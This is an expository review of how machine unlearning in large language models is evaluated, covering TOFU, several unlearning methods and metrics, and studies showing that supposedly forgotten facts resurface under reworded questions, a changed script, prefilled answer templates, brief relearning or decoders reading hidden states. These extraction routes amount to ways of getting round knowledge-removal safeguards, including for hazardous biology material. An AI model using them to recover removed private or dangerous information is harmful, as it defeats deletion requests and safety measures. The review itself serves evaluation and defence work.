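# Asking the Same Fact in Many Ways: Paraphrase Diversity and Residual Knowledge in Unlearning Evaluations

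## Unlearning and the questions used to test it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain material. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, this material is usually text or facts, such as a private person's details, copyrighted passages, or knowledge that would help someone do harm. These models learn by predicting the next word in huge collections of web text, and they can repeat some of that text when prompted. People may want it removed, and the European Union's "right to be forgotten" gives such requests a legal basis. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) interpret this right in its strictest sense, as requiring that nobody can recover the information at all.

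Researchers cannot easily tell from the model itself whether a method meets such a demand, because the model consists of billions of numbers with no entry for any single fact. They therefore ask the model questions and score its answers. But a model can fail one question and still reveal the fact when the question is reworded, so a method's measured success depends partly on which questions the researchers choose.

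### The standard: a model that never saw the material

The surest way to remove something from a model is to train a new model on everything else. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) calls this the strongest remedy available, but typically impractical because of the cost of training. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing model with a short further round of training. They use a forget set, which contains the text to remove, and a retain set, which contains text whose knowledge the model should keep.

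The standard for unlearning is still a model retrained without the forget set, here called the reference model (many papers call it the oracle). It shows how a model would behave after complete forgetting, so an unlearned model succeeds to the extent that it behaves the same way. This does not require getting every question wrong. A model that never read about a certain novelist may still guess her nationality from her name, and its answer will share words with the correct one because both repeat words from the question.

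Scoring far below the reference model is a bad sign. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports that several methods produced models whose answers overlapped with the correct ones much less than a retrained model's did, and that most of what those models wrote was nonsense.

### TOFU

Training a reference model is practical only if the facts entered the model late and in a small batch. *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning; Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) meets this condition by using invented people. The researchers had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, each consisting of 20 questions and answers. They fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre, parents' professions and other attributes in advance, because GPT-4 otherwise kept producing writers born around 1975 whose book titles were full of "echoes" and "whispers".

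The researchers first train an ordinary model on all 4,000 question–answer pairs, a step known as fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), went from a word-overlap score of 0.36 to 0.98 on these questions, so it had clearly learned the material. Because it scored 0.36 before it was trained on anything about the authors, a low score should not be taken as evidence of knowledge.

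The researchers then choose 1, 5 or 10% of the invented authors to forget, which is 2, 10 or 20 people. The 40, 200 or 400 questions about them form the forget set. An unlearning method gets this set and a computing budget proportional to its size. The researchers also fine-tune a second copy of the original model on only the remaining authors, as a reference model. They compare the unlearned model with the reference model on the forget set, and also check how well the unlearned model has retained facts about the other invented authors, facts about real authors, and general knowledge of the world.

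Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods and judged all of them weak. With 1% of the authors to forget, a statistical test could always tell the unlearned model from the reference model. With more to forget, some models came close to the reference model on the forget set but became unusable for anything else. Over-forgetting, the loss of other knowledge, was uneven in one run on Llama-2-7B. Scores fell sharply for the remaining invented authors, less for real authors, and hardly at all for world facts.

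*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models, so TOFU's design choices have spread widely. TOFU uses the same forget-set questions to teach the model the facts, to unlearn them, and to test whether the model has forgotten them. Maini and colleagues, who created TOFU, asked whether unlearning would carry over to other phrasings, and thought it possible that a method changes the model's output only for a particular question and others close to it.

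### Five methods

Most unlearning methods minimise a sum of two terms, one for the forget set and one for the retain set, with weights that set how much each counts. They differ mainly in the first term. Five of them recur throughout the experiments:

- GradDiff (gradient difference) pushes down the probability of the correct answers in the forget set while it holds up the probability of the answers in the retain set.
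- NPO (negative preference optimisation) also pushes down the forget-set answers, but it compares their probability with the value before unlearning and eases off once the probability has dropped far below that value.
- SimNPO leaves out the comparison with the earlier model and goes by the answer's average log-probability per token, tokens being the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.
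- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) alters the model's inner layers so that text from the forget set sends its internal activations in a random direction.
- JensUn trains the model to meet forget-set questions with a fixed refusal, "No idea", and keeps its output on the retain set close to the original model's, using a bounded measure of distance (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) for both.

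GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU train the model away from the old answer without specifying a new one, so the model may invent an answer or repeat the same words. GradDiff is especially prone to this because its forget-set term has no lower limit, so further training can always reduce it by damaging the model more. Training the model to give a fixed refusal avoids this problem in principle, but not always in practice. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows a JensUn model that began its refusal with "No" and went on to name the rock band No Doubt and its lead singer.

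These differences complicate testing because gibberish, a false answer and a refusal all count as failures to give the fact, but none of them proves that the fact is gone from the model.

### Scoring one answer

Ordinary models learn from the web that the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986. Peleg and colleagues include this fact in SUITE, a collection of real facts for unlearning experiments, with the question "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" This is a direct question, meaning that it names the subject and asks for the fact. The answer is a specific number that a model is unlikely to guess, which is an advantage over the many yes-or-no questions in TOFU. Researchers have three common ways to score a model's reply after unlearning.

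The oldest measure is word overlap, usually ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that the reply and the correct answer share in the same order, gaps allowed. The version most relevant here divides the length of that series by the number of words in the correct answer. The score takes little compute and needs no second model, but it gives the words that carry the fact no more weight than the others. In an example from Singh and colleagues, the correct answer is "The capital of France is Paris." The false reply "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83 because five of the six words match, while the true reply "Paris is the capital of France" scores 0.5.

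ROUGE-L also misjudges answers to the shuttle question. If the stored answer is "The Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff", the same sentence with 37 in place of 73 matches seven of the eight words and scores 0.875. The correct answer "One minute and thirteen seconds" matches only one word. ROUGE-L can therefore overrate wrong answers and underrate correct ones, and the errors are large for short factual answers.

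A second approach ignores what the model writes and looks at the probability it gives to the correct answer. The researcher feeds in the question, then the correct answer one token at a time, and records how probable the model found each token given everything before it. Multiplying these values would penalise long answers, so the usual score is

P(a | q)^(1/|a|),

where q is the question, a the answer and |a| its length in tokens. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the score is its square root, 0.6.

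Measuring the probability of the right answer catches a case that word overlap misses. A model may have learned to refuse, or to rank a wrong answer first, while the right answer keeps nearly all its old probability. Maini and colleagues call this an illusion of forgetting. But the score measures only one exact wording of the answer, and fine-tuning inflates the probability of the wording it used.

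TOFU's main measure corrects for this with a reworded version of the correct answer and five false answers. It divides the average probability of the false answers by the probability of the reworded correct one. A statistical test then compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with that in the reference model. The measure rewords only the answer, not the question.

The third way is to have an LLM judge, a second language model, decide whether the reply reveals the fact. Singh and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the question, the correct answer and the reply, and required a yes or a no. Their instructions tell the judge to accept converted units, so "one minute and thirteen seconds" would count as correct, and to treat a reply as a disclosure if it denies the fact and then states it.

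To check the judge, Singh and colleagues showed six people 360 of its verdicts. The six were unanimous on 96.7% of them, and the researchers report that the judge matched human opinion far better than ROUGE-L did. The reviewers saw each verdict before giving their own, which may have influenced them. Such judges also make their own kinds of mistakes, but they are clearly better than ROUGE-L for questions with short factual answers, at least when the researcher cares about what the model says rather than the underlying probabilities.

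### The normalised residual

A raw score says little until one knows where the model started and where complete forgetting would have left it. Skow and colleagues build both into one number, the normalised residual:

R = (p_U − p_O) / (p_FT − p_O)

p is the probability score described above, averaged over a group of questions. U is the unlearned model, O the reference model, and FT the fine-tuned model before unlearning. The denominator is the increase in p from training on the forget set, and the numerator is the part of that increase that remains after unlearning.

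Suppose the model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.90 before unlearning and gives them 0.30 afterwards, while the reference model, which never saw them, gives them 0.10. Then R = (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, so a quarter of the acquired knowledge remains. R = 0 would mean that the model matched the reference model, and R = 1 would mean that unlearning had no effect.

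R can also fall below zero. If the unlearned model gave the answers only 0.02, R would be −0.10 and removal 110%, meaning the model now gives the true answers a lower probability than a model that never learned them would. GradDiff averaged 110.5% removal when Skow and colleagues put questions and answers in languages other than the one used for unlearning.

When fine-tuning added little, the denominator of R is small, so small changes in p_U move R a lot. With p_FT at 0.15 and p_O at 0.10, a change of 0.01 in p_U moves R by 0.2. R is also an average, so a value of 0.25 can mean that every fact has been weakened by three quarters, or that three facts in four are gone and the fourth is intact. The difference matters to someone who asked to have one particular fact deleted.

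R also needs a reference model, and none exists for the Challenger fact because it is impractical to retrain Llama on web data that omits the disaster. Work on real facts therefore relies on LLM judges and compares the unlearned model with the original. Nearly all of this work, on both real and invented facts, uses fairly small models of roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters. Singh and colleagues stopped at 8 billion because they lacked computing power. They expect their conclusions to hold for larger models but have not tested that.

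### Which way the error runs

Each of these scores applies to the reply to one question, and a correct reply is stronger evidence than a failed one. If a model answers "73", it almost certainly still has the fact. If it answers "No idea", the fact may be gone, or the model may still give the number when asked differently, having learned only to refuse that question. Residual knowledge is knowledge from the forget set that someone can still get out of the model. A probe, meaning one question that tests one fact, can easily miss it.

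A probe set (all the questions used to test a model after unlearning) that misses residual knowledge makes unlearning look better than it is. Testing more facts does not help. Moving from 40 facts to 400, with one question for each, gives a steadier average, but if the method has suppressed the one wording that the researchers use, the average is still wrong. It can help to ask more than one question per fact and combine the answers with a stricter rule, such as worst-case scoring, which counts a fact as forgotten only if none of its questions brings it out.

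## Why forgetting can depend on the wording of a question

Unlearning methods work on text rather than on facts, so a researcher who wants a model to forget how long the Challenger flew has to supply at least one question and answer that express this fact. The method then adjusts the model until it no longer gives that answer to that question. Whether other questions about the flight still elicit the answer depends on how the model processes them.

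### How an update spreads from one wording to another

The simplest case is gradient ascent, the forgetting half of GradDiff. For a question q with answer a, the method uses log P(a | q), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer after exactly that prompt. The gradient, ∇ log P(a | q), has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the log-probability changes as that parameter increases. The method moves each parameter slightly in the direction opposite to its entry's sign, which makes the answer less probable.

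Suppose q′ is another wording of the same question and η is the size of the step. One small step then changes the answer's log-probability after q′ by approximately

Δ log P(a | q′) ≈ −η ∇ log P(a | q) · ∇ log P(a | q′).

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If q′ is q itself, the products are squares and their sum cannot be negative, so the answer to the trained question becomes less probable. For a different wording, the sum is large if the answer depends on the same parameters in the same way. If the answer depends on other parameters, the sum is close to zero and the answer's probability barely changes.

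NPO and SimNPO follow the same gradient with varying weights, so the same reasoning applies to them. RMU targets activations rather than the answer's probability, but it also uses only the text the researcher supplies.

The forget loss falls with any change that makes the answer improbable after the trained prompts. The model could lose the link between the Challenger and the number 73, or it could learn to produce a refusal or nonsense whenever a question contains a surface cue that the forget-set questions share, such as the words "How many seconds after liftoff". In the second case, the model still stores the fact, and a question without the cue may bring it out. A test that reuses the training questions, as TOFU's does, cannot distinguish between the two cases.

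Skow and colleagues provide some evidence that forgetting spreads between inputs that a model processes similarly, although they studied languages rather than paraphrases. Using harmless text, they measured how close a model's activations for a question were to those for its translation, compared with those for the closest unrelated question. They then chose three of six languages for unlearning, based on how well the measurements predicted they would cover the other three. On two new forget sets and three model families, their choices left 7.8 to 27.3% less residual knowledge in the other three languages than an average choice. Similarity therefore helps predict where forgetting will spread, but it leaves a lot unexplained.

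Their direct use of gradients was less convincing. They gave more weight to languages whose gradients resembled those of the languages left out. On a Qwen model, this reduced the share of replies that revealed a whole fact from 34.3% to 29.6%. When they swapped two of the three weights as a control, the share was 30.9%, so most of the gain did not depend on matching the weights to the right languages.

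### The same question in two scripts

Hindi allows an unusually clean test of the mechanism because people can write it in Devanagari, its native script, or in Latin letters. The words, grammar and meaning stay the same, but the model receives almost entirely different tokens.

Skow and colleagues unlearned TOFU facts using questions in either Romanized or native script, then tested with questions in both, keeping the answers in native script throughout. In one example, they used Romanized questions for unlearning and tested the question "Tell me which genre Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in". The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when they asked in Romanized Hindi, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when they asked in native script. A tester who used only Romanized questions would have concluded that the model had forgotten the fact.

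The full experiment had 16 runs, one for each combination of two model families, two random seeds, two unlearning methods (SimNPO and RMU) and two scripts for the training questions. Each run lasted 100 updates, and the researchers tested it on 318 facts about 20 authors. They measured the rise in the answer's negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives the answer. NLL is zero when the model is certain of the answer and grows as the answer becomes less probable. In the Kalkidan Abera example, NLL rose by more than 6.2 for the Romanized question and by 0.03 for the native one.

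The researchers then compared the average rise when training and testing used the same script with the average rise when the scripts differed. They call the difference the matched-form advantage:

| Method | Matched-form advantage (NLL) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 6.05 | 5.83 to 6.27 |
| RMU | 8.26 | 7.66 to 8.80 |

Because NLL is a logarithm, a difference in NLL corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. An advantage of 6.05 means that the probability fell by a factor about 420 times larger when the scripts matched, and an advantage of 8.26 means about 3,900 times larger. Skow and colleagues do not specify whether they averaged or summed the NLL over an answer's tokens. These factors apply to a typical token if they averaged it, and to the whole answer if they summed it. With summing, the difference for a ten-token answer would be only about twofold per token.

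The effect is far from zero under either interpretation. The intervals come from resampling the 20 authors, so they do not measure how much the result would vary across other models or languages. The runs stopped after a fixed number of updates, and longer training might have caused forgetting in the other script as well.

Skow and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress "syntactic routes rather than semantic pathways". But the two questions have identical syntax, so the experiment shows that forgetting depends on the characters that spell the words, which are even more superficial than syntax.

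### Inconsistency before unlearning

The two Hindi questions already had different probabilities before any unlearning, 0.538 and 0.984. This suggests a rival explanation, that models may answer some wordings better than others to begin with and unlearning may weaken all of them equally, so the strongest wordings still work afterwards.

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested language models on ParaRel, a collection of reworded fill-in-the-blank statements about facts, and found that the models often completed two versions of the same statement differently. Those models were much smaller and older than the ones in unlearning experiments, but Skow and colleagues found the same kind of inconsistency in current models. They compared nine types of English paraphrase in pairs and recorded which wording gave the correct answer the higher probability. The type that won most often after unlearning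 with SimNPO won 67.6% of its comparisons, down from 77.7% before unlearning. The ranking of the nine types hardly changed, with a rank correlation of about 0.88. Much of the difference between English paraphrases after unlearning therefore existed beforehand.

The rival explanation cannot account for the Hindi result, because the design cancels out any fixed difference between the scripts. If native-script questions always showed one unit less NLL damage than Romanized ones, whichever script was used in training, this would lower the result equally for one matched combination (trained and tested in native script) and one crossed combination (trained in Romanized, tested in native script). The difference between the matched and crossed averages would not change. An advantage of 6 or 8 units can arise only if the damage is greater in the script used for training, as the mechanism predicts.

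Both effects can be present in one evaluation, and a test after unlearning cannot separate them. A model that fails a reworded question may also have failed it before unlearning, so researchers need its earlier answers to every wording they use. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that a small model, Phi-1.5B, could not answer their chosen questions even before unlearning, so they replaced them with questions it could answer.

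### Templates and names

Changing the script of a question replaces nearly all of its tokens. Yoon and colleagues studied what the suppression depends on when the language and script stay the same. They used relearning, in which an unlearned model recovers forgotten facts during further training. This can happen even when the new training data are harmless and do not contain the facts.

The main experiment used a Llama-2-7B chat model trained on TOFU. The researchers unlearned ten authors using gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. SCRUB trains the model to move away from its original outputs on the forget set while staying close to its original outputs on the retain set. The researchers focused on questions where the model must name an author from their place and date of birth. For example, the correct answer for the author born in Kuwait City in September 1956 is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

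Once the model had stopped giving certain authors' full names, researchers trained it further on one of two sets of questions and answers. One set contained other questions about the same authors, such as their birthplaces or occupations. The other contained full-name questions about different authors, which had the same form but included none of the forgotten names. In one comparison, 23 steps of training on the full-name questions brought back 80% of the forgotten names. Training on the other questions about the same authors brought back none, even though some of the answers contained the name itself, as in "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait."

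The recovered names cannot have come from the full-name questions about other people, so they must have remained in the model. Unlearning had apparently stopped the model from answering questions in that form, and practice with the form restored its ability to answer them. With only ten authors, each name changes the score by about ten percentage points, but the pattern appeared with all three methods.

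To see what had been blocked, Yoon and colleagues split each answer into a template and the name. The answer about the author from Kuwait begins "The full name of the fictitious author born in", repeats the place and date from the question, and ends with the name. Everything before the name is template. The probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(answer | q) = P(template | q) × P(name | q, template).

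An unlearning method can make this product small by lowering either factor. If both factors start at 0.9, the product is 0.81. Cutting the first to 0.001 reduces the product to 0.0009, even though the probability of the name given the template is still 0.9. Templates are easy to suppress because they recur across many answers, so the updates from different examples reinforce each other, whereas each name occurs in only a few answers.

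The measurements fit this account. During unlearning, the average NLL of the template tokens rose relative to that of the name tokens. When Yoon and colleagues supplied the template themselves, the model continued with the correct name in about 90% of cases, even after it had largely stopped answering the plain question. This is direct evidence that the name was still available. Many chat services do not let users write the beginning of the model's reply, but anyone who has the model's parameters can.

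If a uniform question form causes the problem, varying it should help. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the full-name questions in different structures. One new version states that a person born in Kuwait City on that date became a known author, then asks "do you know who it was?" The researchers discarded versions that changed the meaning or were too similar to each other. Their examples vary only the questions and keep TOFU's original answers.

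With this varied forget set, the negative log-likelihood of templates and names rose about equally. When given the template, the model now produced 30% of the names after 25 unlearning steps and none at later checkpoints. After 50 steps of gradient-ascent unlearning, further training on full-name questions no longer restored any names.

General damage could also stop a model from giving the names, since a badly damaged model reveals nothing. But the model that had unlearned from varied questions, which no longer gave the names, was less damaged than the other one. It averaged 0.31 on the remaining invented authors, compared with 0.16 for the other model, and 0.49 on real authors, compared with 0.40. Both models had lost much of what they should have kept.

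The findings on relearning also apply, though less clearly, to facts a model learned in its original training. Yoon and colleagues made Llama-2-7B unlearn material about Harry Potter and tested it on ten trivia questions. Similar questions about other fictional worlds, such as "What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?", restored its performance. Passages about Harry Potter had little effect, although they contained answers to five of the ten questions.

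In an experiment on biomedical text, the best way to restore forgotten knowledge was to train the model on sentences that kept the structure of the forgotten article but replaced the answers with nonsense words. This worked better than training on questions shaped like the test questions, which suggests that the suppression depends on the form of the text used for unlearning. However, the altered article still named the enzyme that the test questions asked about, so the experiment did not fully separate the effect of form from that of topic.

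Yoon and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier benchmark that had attributed relearning mainly to shared topics. In some cases, the data sets closer in topic had received more training steps. With equal steps and each set judged at its best point, most of their advantage disappeared. For Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored answers about as well as text about the character. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the filler's similar form, but the similarity scores for the three data sets were 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and such small differences explain little. More plausibly, some suppression is so fragile that almost any further training disturbs it.

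Methods that teach a refusal seem especially fragile. Models trained to reply "I don't know" stopped giving the names sooner than models trained with gradient ascent or NPO, but recovered nearly all the names within a few steps of training on full-name questions. This would be expected if the models had learned to refuse the question but retained the fact.

### Answers in the hidden states

Relearning changes the model, which makes it harder to tell whether the recovered knowledge was there before. Another approach leaves the model unchanged and looks for the answer in its hidden states, the activations that each layer passes to the next.

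*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) begins with a mathematical argument for why an answer could remain in a model's hidden state without affecting its output. The last layer of a language model converts the final hidden state R into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. With only two tokens, for example, scores of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities (73% and 27%) as scores of 5 and 4. If a shift of R in some direction adds the same amount to every score, the output therefore stays the same.

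The researchers use a number ε to measure how unevenly a shift in that direction changes the scores. Under their assumptions, the information about the answer that reaches the output is at most ε² times the variance of the answer's signal along that direction. The information in R has a lower bound that does not depend on ε, so when ε is zero, the output contains no information about the answer while R may contain a great deal. The theorem proves that the output and hidden state can differ in this way, but not that unlearning causes the difference.

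Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output layer, which they call a decoder, for the hidden states of each layer. Each decoder started as a copy of the model's own output layer. They trained it on 80% of the forget-set questions with their correct answers, left the rest of the model unchanged, and tested it on the other 20%. For TOFU, they used 320 questions for training and 80 for testing.

One test question, based on a news article, asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. A Llama-2-7B model that had unlearned the article with NPO answered 2004, and one that had unlearned it with SimNPO answered 2000. The decoders attached to layer 28 gave 2005 for both models. Decoders generally recovered more than the models' own answers revealed on questions about fictional writers, news articles and hazardous biology. The results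 on fictional writers, from the TOFU benchmark, are weaker evidence because they come from a 1-billion-parameter model that scored only 26.7% on the forget set before unlearning.

A correct answer to a held-out question is good evidence that the hidden states contain something useful, because the decoder never trained on that question. However, it may have trained on related questions. In TOFU, details such as an author's name, genre and birthplace recur in several answers. If questions about one author were in both the training and held-out sets, the decoder could have learned some of these details itself. Some answers can also be guessed. Running the same procedure on a reference model would show how well a decoder does without any residual knowledge, but Reisizadeh and colleagues compared their results only with the model before unlearning.

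Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, do include a retrained model, but they measure whether a model's hidden states reveal that a question belonged to the forget set. They trained simple classifiers to detect this, then estimated how much of this information the original and unlearned models shared. They report it in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The unlearned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, shared 0.07 to 0.45 bits with the originals. The retrained models shared only 0.002 or 0.003 bits, so the questions alone did not reveal which set they came from.

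This control makes it very likely that traces of the forget set survive unlearning, but it does not show that the answers survive. A classifier can recognise a forget-set question without access to its answer, and it might do so because unlearning has made the model respond distinctively to that question.

The estimates are also rough. The information removed and the information retained should add up to what the original model had, so the total should be the same for every unlearning method. For the Llama model, the total is 0.63 bits with gradient ascent and 0.89 bits with RMU. The gap between unlearned and retrained models is too large for such errors to explain easily, but small differences between methods mean little.

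The two kinds of hidden-state readout can rank the same unlearning method differently. In the classifier study, RMU left the least information of the five methods on all three models. In the decoder study, RMU did well as an unlearning method on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, but decoders recovered more after RMU than after the other methods. The studies used different models and material, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Still, a low score on one readout doesn't prove that another would find nothing.

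It is also unclear how much of the hidden information affects a model's behaviour. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested this indirectly with a method that trains the model during unlearning to make the decoders fail. They then briefly fine-tuned the unlearned models on part of the forget set. On news articles, the model trained against decoders recovered less of the original text than one trained with NPO alone (26.8 against 41.5 on a word-overlap score). On TOFU, the two models recovered equally (20.4% each).

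Unlike an ordinary user, a decoder reads the model's activations directly and has correct answers to learn from. It may therefore recover an answer that the model would not give to any question a person would ask. To find out whether the model would give that answer, researchers still have to question it in wordings that differ from those used to make it forget.

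## Changes of wording, grammar, format and language

A paraphrase can change a single word ending or the whole vocabulary. The Hindi experiment was an extreme case because the change of script replaced almost every token. People who rephrase a question usually change much less, such as by choosing a synonym, turning the question into a request, or moving a date to the front. In some tests, these smaller changes bring back many facts that a model seemed to have forgotten, and in others almost none.

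### A catalogue of paraphrases

To compare kinds of rewording, Skow and colleagues built the Cross-Lingual Unlearning Tensor, a dataset that varies the language of the question, the language of the answer, and the wording within one language. For the wording, they used Kovatchev, Martí and Salamó's 2018 typology, which has 25 types of paraphrase in seven groups. One type, called identity, leaves the sentence unchanged and serves as a control.

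The table applies seven of the types to a made-up question about an invented novelist, "Which prize did Ana Ruiz win for her first novel?"

| Type | Reworded question |
|---|---|
| Inflection (number, tense or person) | Which prizes did Ana Ruiz win for her first novel? |
| Modal verb | Which prize was Ana Ruiz able to win for her first novel? |
| Synonym | Which award did Ana Ruiz win for her first novel? |
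| Voice | Which prize was won by Ana Ruiz for her first novel? |
| Subordination | Which prize did Ana Ruiz win for the novel that she published first? |
| Sentence form | Tell me which prize Ana Ruiz won for her first novel. |
| Word order | For her first novel, which prize did Ana Ruiz win? |

The remaining types include changes of spelling, punctuation and negation, and questions that express the same content through an inference. Even a small change can slightly alter the meaning. For example, the plural "prizes" suggests that there were several.

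GPT-5.4 wrote the paraphrases in English from each TOFU question and its correct answer. Not every type suits every question; for example, a question whose verb has no object cannot become passive. The 4,000 questions yielded 52,916 paraphrases, about 13 each. Skow and colleagues also translated paraphrases of seven types into 40 languages.

### Which wordings keep the answer accessible

The researchers ranked nine types of English paraphrase by comparing them in pairs after unlearning with SimNPO. A type's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the model gave the correct answer a higher probability with that type than with the other. A tie counts as half a win, and the rate is averaged over the eight other types and three model families.

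One example question asked for an author born in Baku in October 1987. After unlearning, the correct answer had a probability of 0.827 when the question began "Tell me" and 0.621 when it began "What is" and gave the date before the place. The first wording wins this comparison, but it would also have won with probabilities of 0.010 and 0.009. A high win rate therefore does not mean that a wording elicits much residual knowledge.

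| Type | Questions | Win rate before (%) | Win rate after (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal verb | 28 | 77.7 | 67.6 | −10.1 |
| Subordination | 63 | 54.5 | 58.8 | +4.3 |
| Sentence form | 100 | 53.7 | 58.1 | +4.4 |
| Synonym (usual) | 91 | 52.1 | 47.4 | −4.7 |
| Synonym (in context) | 92 | 53.0 | 45.7 | −7.3 |
| Discourse structure | 89 | 37.3 | 44.2 | +6.9 |
| One word for several, or the reverse | 61 | 45.3 | 43.4 | −1.9 |
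| Voice | 26 | 38.8 | 43.0 | +4.2 |
| Word order | 80 | 37.6 | 41.7 | +4.1 |

Modal verbs have the highest win rate in all three model families after unlearning, but their win rate and their lead were both larger before it. Their first place therefore doesn't suggest that unlearning works worst on them. If unlearning weakened all nine wordings equally, each would keep its old win rate, so only a rise would suggest that unlearning weakened a wording less than its competitors.

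A rise can also have other causes. The nine rates always average 50%, so one can rise only if another falls. The fall in modal verbs alone would raise the other eight by an average of about 1.3 points. Unlearning may also disturb the probabilities partly at random, which would pull every rate towards 50%. This disturbance could explain much of the rise in discourse structure, voice and word order, which all started below 40%. It cannot explain why subordination and sentence form, which started above 50%, rose further.

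The direction of the changes fits earlier evidence that suppression is tied to the form of a question. All five types that rose rearrange the sentence, while the three that mainly replace vocabulary fell. However, the differences are small, and some types have few questions, with only 28 for modal verbs and 26 for voice. Some pairs of types share only 12 questions, so a single question can move their win rate by eight points within a model family. Skow and colleagues give no margins of error for the ranking. The same three types lead in every family, which makes the top of the ranking more credible than the changes of about four points.

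The typology includes inflection but the ranking omits it, so the ranking cannot show whether a change of number, tense or person brings back a forgotten answer. In English, such a change usually alters only one or two tokens, so by the gradient argument, forgetting should carry over well. This is only a prediction, and it is weaker for languages such as Russian or Turkish, where a change of tense or person can alter more of the sentence.

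### Reworded questions in TOFU

Other researchers have had a language model rewrite TOFU questions freely, which usually changes several features at once. Choi, Yang and Park (2026) did this in *SAUL* to test an unlearning method of the same name. SAUL sets a target for how badly the model being unlearned must do on the forget set, and stops making it worse once it reaches that target. The method is also designed to keep the forgetting stable under small changes to the model's parameters.

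The test used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and the smallest TOFU forget set, which has 40 questions about two authors. A GPT-based judge decided whether each reply matched the correct answer. Two of the competing methods were PDU, which limits how much performance on the retain set may drop, and BLUR, which prioritizes forgetting over retention.

| Model | Correct on original questions (%) | Correct on reworded questions (%) |
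|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 82.5 | 50.0 |
| SAUL | about 1 or less | 1.5 |
| PDU | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| BLUR | 36.0 | 49.0 |

Rewording the questions made the original model less accurate, but made the PDU model reveal more than four times as many facts. PDU must have suppressed answers to the original wordings much more than answers to the new ones, because a general difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions cannot produce this reversal.

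PDU left 10% of the original model's correct answers to the original questions, and BLUR left 44%. When the questions were reworded, PDU left 73% of the original model's correct answers to them, and BLUR left 98%.

The drop from 82.5 to 50% before unlearning reveals a weakness of TOFU. The model had learned each fact from a single wording and could not recall many of them in any other wording. Accuracy also fell for the authors it was supposed to remember, from 90 to 57%. For about half the forget set, failing the reworded question after unlearning is therefore not evidence of forgetting.

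Rewording the questions made very little difference with SAUL. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that its forgetting does not depend on how the questions are phrased. Several simpler variants did about as well, revealing 0.5 to 2.5% of the facts. The researchers had tuned most of these methods until the replies to the original questions contained almost no words from the correct answers, but PDU and BLUR stayed well above that level. Strongly suppressing the answers to one wording may therefore carry over to other wordings better than partial suppression does.

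Part of that carry-over may be general damage to the model. One variant, which simply used separate optimisers for forgetting and retention, revealed only 0.5% of the reworded facts. But its accuracy on questions about real authors was 47%, compared with 64% for SAUL and 77% for the original model. Reworded questions also usually keep the author's name, so with only two authors to forget, a model could pass by learning to fail on any question that contains either name.

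Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, used a wider range of prompts and a larger forget set of 400 questions. Their method, also called Cascade, weakens the parts of the model that respond most to the forget set, compresses its internal representations of that material, and lowers the probability of the correct answers. They asked for each fact in five ways:

- the original question
- a paraphrase
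- a general request for information about the author
- a prompt with a gap or other partial clue
- an explicit demand to recover the answer

In one example paraphrase, "author" became "writer" and "05/11/1991" became "November 5th, 1991". The new date removes an ambiguity, because some readers would take the original to mean 11 May. A paraphrase that looks equivalent can therefore change more than the wording.

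Each model produced 4,400 replies. The researchers counted how often a reply contained the correct answer or a known alias, and measured word overlap with ROUGE-L. They averaged the results over the five kinds of prompt, so these figures measure resistance to reformulation in general, not just to paraphrase.

| Model | Contains the answer (%) | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 9.27 | 0.445 |
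| Reference model | 0.32 | 0.304 |
| SimNPO | 5.38 | 0.414 |
| RMU | 0.62 | 0.288 |
| NPO | 0.00 | 0.268 |
| PDU | 0.35 | 0.230 |
| Cascade | 0.10 | 0.043 |

Even the model that had learned the facts scored only 9.27% on the first measure, probably because most of TOFU's stored answers are full sentences that a reply rarely repeats exactly. A score near zero on this measure is therefore weak evidence of forgetting. SimNPO is the clear failure by word overlap, retaining 78% of the gap between the original model and the reference model.

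NPO's overlap of 0.268 gives no indication of residual knowledge, because the reference model scored higher, at 0.304. Yu and colleagues interpret NPO's score as a sign of partial recovery that the exact measure missed. Cascade's 0.043 is far below the reference model's score, so its replies do not resemble those of a model never trained on the authors. Cascade did better in a separate test on the original questions, where a Llama model with 3 billion parameters gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.163 after Cascade, compared with 0.124 for the reference model.

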